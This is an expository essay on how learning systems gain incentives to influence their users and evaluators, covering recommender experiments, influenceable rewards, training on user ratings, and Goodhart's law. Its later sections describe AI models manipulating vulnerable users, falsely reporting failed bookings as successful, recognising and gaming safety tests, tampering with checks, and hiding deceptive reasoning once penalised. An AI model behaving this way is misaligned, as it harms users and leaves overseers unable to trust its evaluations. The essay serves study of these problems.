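A path in a diagram shows what an optimal system would do, but training may never find that behaviour. Krueger and colleagues therefore call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. In their recommender example, the incentive to drive away users whose clicks are hard to predict is present, but it stays hidden if the training method never accounts for which users return. Even if the incentive is revealed, the learner may not pursue it, because driving the right people away is hard to learn.

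To find out which training methods reveal incentives, Krueger and colleagues built tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. In the supervised-learning test, the learner forecasts two random numbers, both with an average of zero. The second always has a variance of 1. The variance of the first is σ², unless the learner's previous forecast for the second was above 0.5, in which case the first is exactly zero. With σ² = 1, the expected squared errors are:

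| Forecast for the second number | Error on the first | Error on the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Just above 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The intended solution is to forecast zero for both numbers, and a learner fails to the extent that it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second. In the terms of performative prediction, zero is the stable forecast, and the forecast above 0.5 has the lowest performative risk. Krueger and colleagues cite no work on strategic classification or performative prediction, although Perdomo and colleagues' paper on the latter came out the same year.

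Ordinary gradient descent passes the test because each step fits the forecast to numbers that have already arrived. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning algorithms. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to forecast above 0.5 has a lower error and gets copied. With large populations, learners trained this way often failed the test, although the performance measure had not changed.

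A test for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, uses a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Krueger and colleagues test whether an agent set to care only about its present reward will still act to change its future circumstances. In each round, defecting earns the agent half a point more than cooperating but reduces its reward in the next round by a full point. An agent that ignores the future should therefore defect, so cooperating counts as failing the test. Agents without population-based training passed, while those with it often failed, especially with large populations and short intervals between population updates.

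They failed even when selection took place after every round, so a longer time horizon cannot explain the failure. Suppose that everyone cooperates and one agent switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 and selection copies it, but from the next round on its own earlier defection lowers its reward to −1/2, which puts it among the worst agents. Selection thus removes defectors because an agent's present policy is evidence of what it did in the previous round.

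Krueger and colleagues isolated this second mechanism using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, without a population of learners. If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would look better by half a point, but an agent mostly repeats its last move. Its experience of defecting therefore comes mainly from streaks of defection, which earn −1/2 a round, and its experience of cooperating from streaks of cooperation, which earn 0, so the two can look about equally good. In 3 of 5 runs the agent went on cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. A larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, had 10 failures. These figures are weak evidence of how often Q-learning would fail elsewhere, because the researchers had to give the agent an invented memory and a chosen starting state, without which it always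 learned to defect. The runs do show that an incentive can affect what an agent learns without any selection between learners.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so a learner that makes the next round easier has left by then and its successor benefits. This restored nearly normal behaviour in both tests, except in small populations with very short intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

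### A simulated news service

The remedy did not work in a more realistic case. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts what the current reader will click and puts an article at the top of the page. Readers who like the top article become more likely to return, and every reader who sees it becomes more interested in its topic. This is consistent with experiments in which people found a false story more believable if they had seen it before.

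The experiment had 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, with matched random starting conditions. Population-based training selected only for accuracy. It made the network accurate sooner, but it also made the readership and the readers' interests change faster, and it increased the total change in interests. After a few hundred steps, the readership had usually shrunk to a single type.

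The researchers built this simulation so that readers change regardless of what the network does. A network that learns faster might also change its readers faster for that reason alone, so comparing networks of equal accuracy is more informative. In that comparison, selection produced more change than ordinary training only above 60 percent accuracy, and less below it. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The pattern also depended on the simulation's settings, and held when the types of reader were about equally common at the start and the readership changed faster than individual interests did.

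Context swapping made no significant difference to the readers when combined with selection, and without selection it mostly slowed learning. When a network moves to another copy of the service, the readers there have already developed different interests, so what it has learned no longer fits them. The method works only if the copies are interchangeable, and a system that changes its users makes them differ.

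Bengio and colleagues forbid a small version of this selection when they rule out choosing between finished models by their live error.

### No neutral choice of reward

Designers would not need to hide an incentive if they could write a reward that gave the system no reason to influence people in bad ways. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines why such a reward is hard to write. Its model extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts in steps. At each step, the world has a state s and the person has a cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change both. The reward function R_θ gives the person's evaluation of each step when her cognitive state is θ, so the same step can get different scores under different values of θ.

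In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing, which scores 0. At first, Bob rates being shown the content at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100, but he returns to his old self if the system stops showing it. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing the content at every step loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one. Over any period longer than two steps, the best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

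Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mostly in which version of Bob judges the outcome. The table assumes that Bob starts with his old preferences.

| Objective | Who judges each step | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | Converted, if there are three or more steps | Pays for changing him |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Converted, even with one step | Ignores all earlier objections |
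| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Left alone | Locks in whatever he thought first |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have become without the system | Left alone | Rules out helping him beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is, with no influence allowed | Left alone | Often permits no action at all |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, with no look ahead | Left alone | Still pays for influence that works at once |
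| Privileged reward | A version of Bob that the designers pick | Depends on the pick | Someone has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob | Left alone | Often permits no action at all |

The proposed ParetoUD method allows only policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as having no system, then selects an efficient one from among these.

A system judged by Bob's initial preferences would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one, and would pull him back if he drifted away. Such a system can also push people away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would be miserable as one. A system that serves his initial ambition motivates him to write, then keeps him writing when he hates it.

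Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem either. Suppose a viewer gets 5 units of enjoyment a day from a video service. Two weeks of provocative videos would lower this to 3 a day but make her a more avid viewer who gets 6 a day from then on. She would lose 28 units over the two weeks and need 28 more days to recover them, so a system that plans a month ahead would not show her the videos, but one that plans a year ahead would. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, influencing the user is always optimal over a long enough horizon.

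Clickbait works in the opposite direction. Suppose it gives a user 8 units today but only 3 a day afterward because she has stopped trusting the service, while honest content gives her 5 every day. Clickbait has the higher total after one or two days, but the lower total after three. A system optimizing over a short horizon would therefore choose clickbait, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

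The facts of the case do not determine the right objective. The same numbers could describe a tutor and a pupil who hates mathematics until she has done some, and most people would want the tutor to persist. Better knowledge of people's preferences would not help either, because the problem remains even when designers know every reward function exactly, as Carroll and colleagues assume. They conclude that designers have to choose between a cautious system and a judgement about which influence is acceptable. The cautious system adds value only where every version of the person agrees, so it favours inaction, and the judgement may be wrong. They also point out that people help one another without a theory of acceptable influence, which gives some hope of acceptable compromises.

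### Training on users' approval

Companies mostly trained chatbots on ratings from paid annotators, but users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free and reflect what customers like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training on user ratings. They called the result feedback gaming, in which a model earns good ratings by exploiting flaws in how people rate, in ways that harm them. They distinguish this from feedback tampering, in which the system changes a person's judgement more deeply and lastingly.

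The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. Each round of training collected new conversations and ratings, then adjusted the model towards the best-rated answers and away from the worst. The conversations covered therapy-style talks, help with bookings, advice about a risky act, and political questions.

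When every simulated user gave exploitable ratings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy-style conversations, the model began encouraging drug use and violence when users wanted to hear it. In the booking conversations, the model learned to say a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, which the user could not see.

The results were more worrying in a version of the therapy test where only 2 percent of users were open to this kind of manipulation. The model learned to identify those users by cues in their background, encouraged their harmful plans, and gave everyone else sensible advice. This targeting pleases all users, whereas encouraging everyone would please 2 in 100 and put off the other 98. The harm would barely show in an average over all users.

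Countermeasures had mixed results. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking test it stopped the lying, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). With safety data mixed in, they could score better than before while behaving just as badly in the therapy setting.

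The experiment used small models that have long been superseded, and no real people took part. The researchers wrote the prompts that made the simulated users exploitable, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such ratings, not how common they are. Training over conversations of up to ten turns did not increase the harm, perhaps because that training was unstable.

Evidence from real users followed within months. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.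 The update had done well on standard tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Because OpenAI had made several changes at once, its account is an informed diagnosis, not a controlled comparison. Nothing in it suggests that the model singled out vulnerable people the way Williams and colleagues' model did.

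Later research has examined whether users' approval is a poor guide in general. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a model on those ratings would therefore reward the sycophancy that caused these harms.

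Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the same tension in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that it could distort users' views of reality, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users rated conversations with greater potential for these harms more highly. This is a correlation, and the analysis measured potential harm, not actual harm. Even so, the flaw that Williams and colleagues wrote into their simulated users has some counterpart in real ratings.

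### Influence that people want

A learning system's influence on its users or data is not bad in itself. Suppose the collision alarm that Krueger and colleagues describe gives 100 correct warnings and drivers avoid 95 of the crashes. A naive measure of accuracy would count only 5 of the warnings as correct, but it would count all 100 if they had come too late to act on. A system that pursued accuracy by influencing drivers would therefore be a worse alarm. A good alarm also changes its own data, but it does so by reducing collisions, which is its purpose.

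A designer who worries about influence might decide to penalise any change in people. Krueger and colleagues warn against confusing this with removing the incentive to change them. Imagine a news service with an article that gives good evidence against something a reader believes, and three ways of rewarding its recommender:

- If the reward is all her later clicks, the recommender promotes the article when changing her mind would make her click more, and withholds it when she would click less.
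- If the reward includes a penalty for any change in her interests, the recommender has an incentive to keep her as she is, and withholds the article however good the evidence.
- If the reward is only the predicted clicks on the article itself, the recommender shows it when she is likely to read it, and her change of mind counts neither for nor against.

Krueger and colleagues often prefer a learning system with no incentive to influence its users over one with an incentive to keep them as they are, because they do not want to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

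But a system with no incentive to change people can still change them for the worse. In the earlier example, if a moderate user clicked on the inflammatory post 4 times instead of 2, the redesigned recommender would show it to her, because 4 is more than 3, and she would become polarised as a side effect. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical case from 2015 in which a model predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other patients. Their risk was lower because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that gave them less care because of the prediction would have harmed them, although the model had no incentive to cause that harm. Finding such harms requires estimating how predictions affect people, which an analysis of the system's incentives does not do.

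Everitt and colleagues' redesign also has the weakness that Carroll and colleagues found in the initial reward. It scores posts by the user's original tastes, so a user who has changed her mind for good reasons keeps getting posts her former self would have clicked. The company could update its model of her, but her new clicks partly reflect what the recommender has shown her. If the recommender has persuaded her to believe conspiracy theories, her clicks would confirm that she likes them.

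## When the system being evaluated is an AI model

A recommender's reward comes from its users. AI models also have to do well on tests that their developers write, such as coding tasks or checks for harmful answers. Developers use the results to guide training and to help decide whether to release a model. This puts the model in the applicant's position and the developer in the software company's.

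| Term | Job applicant | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | The hiring filter | The reward in training, or the standard for release |
| Features | Contributions, test scores | Outputs on test tasks |
| Target variable | Skill at work | Behaviour in real use |
| Source of adaptation | The applicant's choice | Training, and later the model's response to signs of a test |
| Cost of a change | Time, effort or money | Mostly unknown |
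| What the evaluator can alter | The rule | The rule and the model |

The rule, the features and the target variable carry over easily to AI models, but adaptation works differently. An applicant learns about the filter and decides what to change. In training, an algorithm scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The result can look like a best response even if the process involves no knowledge of the rule. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment whose designers wanted to keep digital organisms from replicating quickly. They checked replication rates in particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the others.

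The costs are also harder to measure for a model. Björkegren and colleagues could measure people's costs in Kenya by offering them money to change their habits. The nearest equivalent for a model is how easily training produces one behaviour rather than another. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models earn high scores without doing what their designers intended, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that long or deferential answers are easier to produce than better reasoning, so training drifts towards them. This suggests which way behaviour will shift but doesn't provide a cost function.

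Sorting features into causal and non-causal ones also becomes difficult. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects to causal models of strategic classification because people often change something unrecorded, which then changes the recorded feature. It may then be unclear whether the recorded feature is causal. The objection applies strongly to AI models, since training changes a model's score only through its internal parameters. A higher score on a coding test can come from better programming or from familiarity with that kind of test.

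### Causal Goodhart and gaming

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can stop tracking a goal:

- **Regressional:** choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors.
- **Extremal:** the measure tracks the goal in the usual range but not at extreme values.
- **Causal:** the evaluator's own action breaks the link.
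- **Adversarial:** someone with different goals breaks it.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the causal variant more narrowly than Manheim and Garrabrant do, as a measure that correlates with the goal without causing it, so changing the measure may not affect the goal. For example, raising students' recorded grades does not teach them anything. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition also covers cases where nobody has made a mistake about causes. Someone could choose windmill sites using an accurate model of wind speeds, then build so many windmills that the wind changes.

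Gaming, in Miller and colleagues' sense, can involve the same causal arrows as the teacher's grades, but the person being evaluated is the one who acts. Manheim and Garrabrant classify such cases under the adversarial variant and call them cobra effects, after a story that authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. An applicant who pads her contributions does much the same thing.

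If a developer's training algorithm increases a correlate of quality, this is causal Goodhart, because the developer intervened. A trained model that detects a test and changes its outputs is closer to adversarial Goodhart.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a model that predicts human ratings may learn to reward length. Suppose length is informativeness plus padding, the two are independent with equal variance, and quality equals informativeness. Existing answers that are two units longer than average are then, on average, one unit better. But if training adds two units of padding to every answer, quality doesn't change. A developer who checks the reward on existing answers will therefore find that length predicts quality, and will discover the problem only after training a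 model on that reward.

Manheim and Garrabrant would call only the second case causal Goodhart, because picking among finished answers is selection, not intervention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart and expects the two to look similar in its experiments. It leaves out adversarial Goodhart because 2022 models were too weak for it, and warns that its results may break down once models are capable enough.

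Some adaptations have no counterpart in the hiring game, where an applicant can change her features but not the company's filter. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes models that rewrite the tests or tamper with the logs people use to judge them.

### Effort that follows the measure

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that some of this is unavoidable. Their main result starts from four axioms:

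- The result of a task has at least two qualities that matter.
- The evaluation captures fewer qualities than matter.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent's total effort is limited.

The proof also needs an assumption about behaviour, that the agent divides its effort as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities. Let wᵢ be the value that the developer places on quality i, and rᵢ the reward that the evaluation gives it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent. The agent's weights are then

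measured quality: λ·rᵢ + (1 − λ)·wᵢ

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)·wᵢ

Each quality rises with effort, with diminishing returns. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the developer would want, and usually puts in less. The total value is always below the best possible.

For example, suppose a coding agent has ten hours of computation to divide between passing tests, which the evaluation measures, and security, which it doesn't. The developer values both equally, each quality is the square root of the hours spent on it, and wᵢ and rᵢ are 1, so the ideal division is five hours each. With λ = 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5, so it spends eight hours on passing tests and two on security. With λ = 0.9, it spends about six minutes on security.

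Wang and Huang present this as an example of Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model of jobs with several tasks, in which people shift effort away from what is hard to measure. Miller and colleagues cite the same paper for the opposite possibility, that effort on one task makes another easier. Wang and Huang's model divides a fixed amount of effort among separate qualities, so more effort on one always leaves less for the others. They acknowledge that some effort improves several qualities at once, for example when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence, and say this reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

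The result compares the agent with an ideal one. It does not show whether training on an imperfect measure is better than no training, which is the kind of question I(f) is used to answer. The model is a poor guide to this question because, if the evaluation measures nothing, every weight is (1 − λ)·wᵢ and the agent divides its effort perfectly. A single score would cause no distortion if it weighted every quality as the developer does, so the number of measures is not what matters most.

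These features also weaken a second result, about agents that use tools. Under a fifth axiom, pairs of tools create qualities of their own, such as whether the agent passes one tool's output correctly to the next. The number of qualities therefore grows with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. Wang and Huang infer that the distortion keeps growing, but this does not follow from their model. The table uses the weights from the coding example with λ = 0.5, for a case where a fifth of tool pairs interact and the developer measures 1.5 qualities per tool.

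| Tools | Qualities that matter | Qualities measured | Value lost compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 15 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 150 | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 1,500 | 0.7% |

An evaluation that covers very little draws little effort away from everything else. Developers may still be right to worry about untested combinations of tools, but the reason would be that an AI model is unlikely to do well at things nobody trained it for, which the theoretical model leaves out.

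The same paper contains two conjectures about agents that degrade the evaluation itself. The first is that, above some level of capability, an agent will spend part of its effort making its outputs harder to assess. The second is that making an agent more capable can then leave the developer worse off. Wang and Huang state that both are unproved. The conjectures assume that an evaluation never covers more as agents become more capable, and a proof would still have to show how the net gain from interfering with the evaluation changes with capability.

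### What a passed test shows

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to study how much a developer can learn from a test. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never writes insecure code. Customers then use it 10,000 times. The company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the model is misaligned, meaning it acts as if it gained from writing insecure code in real use. An aligned model never writes insecure code. They stress that the argument assumes only that the model behaves as if it reasoned strategically, not that it has desires.

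One copy of the model takes the tests and another does the work. If the tests look exactly like real use and the working copy has no memory of them, neither copy can tell which situation it is in. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. The model then has to use one probability p of writing insecure code in both settings. Suppose each piece of insecure code in real use is worth 1 to it, and that secure code and not being released are both worth 0. Its expected payoff is

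(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ · 10,000 · p

which is highest at p = 1/1001. A misaligned model that follows this policy has a 37 percent chance of passing, and would then write about ten insecure pieces of code. If the company ran 10,000 tests instead, the chance of passing would still be 37 percent, but the model would write only about one. More tests limit the harm in this case without making it easier to catch the model.

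When the system being evaluated is an AI model, the feature and the target variable are the same behaviour in two settings, and the model can game the test only if it can tell the settings apart. A hiring company doesn't have this advantage, because contributions and skill are different things. If secure code in real use were worth even slightly more than 1/1001 to the misaligned model, its best policy would be never to write insecure code.

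The table shows how the answer depends on what the model can recognise. The recognition rates of 1 and 99 percent are invented.

| Assumption about a misaligned model | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model that passed is misaligned | Insecure outputs in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code 1% of the time, whatever the situation | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Cannot tell tests from real use | 37% | 27% | 10 |
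| Recognises 99% of tests, but never real use | 37% | 27% | 1,000 |
| Recognises 1% of real uses, but never tests | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Always knows which is which | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

A model that recognises 99 percent of tests can behave well in those, so only about ten of the 1,000 tests could catch it writing insecure code. More tests would help, unless the model also sometimes recognises real use. Its best policy is then to write secure code until it sees an unmistakable sign of real use. With 1,000 tests, this policy becomes best once slightly more than one in a thousand real uses contains such a sign. A pass then leaves the company's estimate at 50 percent.

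All of this assumes that the company notices every piece of insecure code. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option, in which the model does as much harm as it can without risking detection. A misaligned model would always prefer this option to honest work, even if it couldn't recognise a test. They offer these models as illustrations and warn against reading the numbers as forecasts.

### Models that respond to tests

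Evidence from 2026 suggests current models can often recognise a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a November study of six models by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. The study compared a safety test of whether a model respects warnings with similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

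Surprisingly, all six models did worse on the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The success rate was 61.3 percent when a model correctly identified the purpose of the test and 22.8 percent when it mistook the test for one of resistance to malicious instructions. The models seem to have adapted to a rule they had misread, as participants in the Kenyan experiment often did. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

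*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from having almost no awareness of evaluations to being nearly as aware of them as American models.

Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models were instructed to follow a rule at the expense of a value such as sympathy. When told that someone might monitor their answers, they followed the rule more often, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so they could not fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording.

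peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one sentence to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The share of attempts in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The post calls its results very tentative, and Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scoring method.

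Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to find the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

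| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Each relies on an assumption about whether the model would have finished the task without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes it never would have, and counting it as success assumes it always would have. Excluding the attempts where the model cheated removes most of the information about long tasks. METR wrote its post under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

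OpenAI's own audits, according to Infobae, have also caught models interfering with the checks and restrictions around their tasks.

### Experiments on models

Miller and colleagues' theorem concerns a designer who has only old records and a cost function. AI developers are in a better position because they can run experiments. Wang and Huang point out that AI agents, unlike people, have controllable incentives, exact budgets and replicable behaviour.

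A developer can therefore observe both sides of the comparison in I(f) by training two copies of the same model, one with a reward and one without. The developer can also change one feature of a situation at a time, as the test of Fable 5.2 did by adding a sentence. If a model cheated on a task, the developer can close the loophole and run the model again to see whether it succeeds honestly.

Such experiments are also easier in some ways than Shavit and colleagues' trial rules for people, because a developer can run many of them before any customer depends on the result. Training a large model repeatedly is still expensive.

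The target variable is hard to measure. To find out whether a reward improved a model's behaviour in real use, the developer has to observe real use or simulate it. Any simulation is another test, which the model may recognise. According to Infobae, OpenAI found that a model can recognise even simulations built from real, anonymised conversations if the simulated tool responses are inconsistent. Records of real use avoid this problem, but they are available only after release and may include few situations in which the model could cause serious harm.

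The knowledge can also go out of date. If studying makes this year's applicants better programmers, it will probably do the same for next year's, but the sentence that barely affected Fable 5.1 had a large effect on its successor. OpenAI also warns that a test environment one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next. A developer may therefore need to repeat its experiments for each model.

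Developers can alter the model, which creates a further problem because each correction is also a rule that the model adapts to. If a developer penalises the cheating it detects and then finds less of it, the model may have stopped cheating or may have become better at hiding it. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case where OpenAI penalised a model for deceptive reasoning, and the model eventually learned to hide the signs while continuing the behaviour.

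For this reason, METR found the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. If future models misbehave much less, METR says it could become more worried, because they may have learned to evade detection. It says an ordinary evaluation before release cannot determine whether they have without deep access to the developer's internal systems. An outside evaluator who sees only a model's outputs is much like the software company, which has an applicant's record but does not know how she got it.
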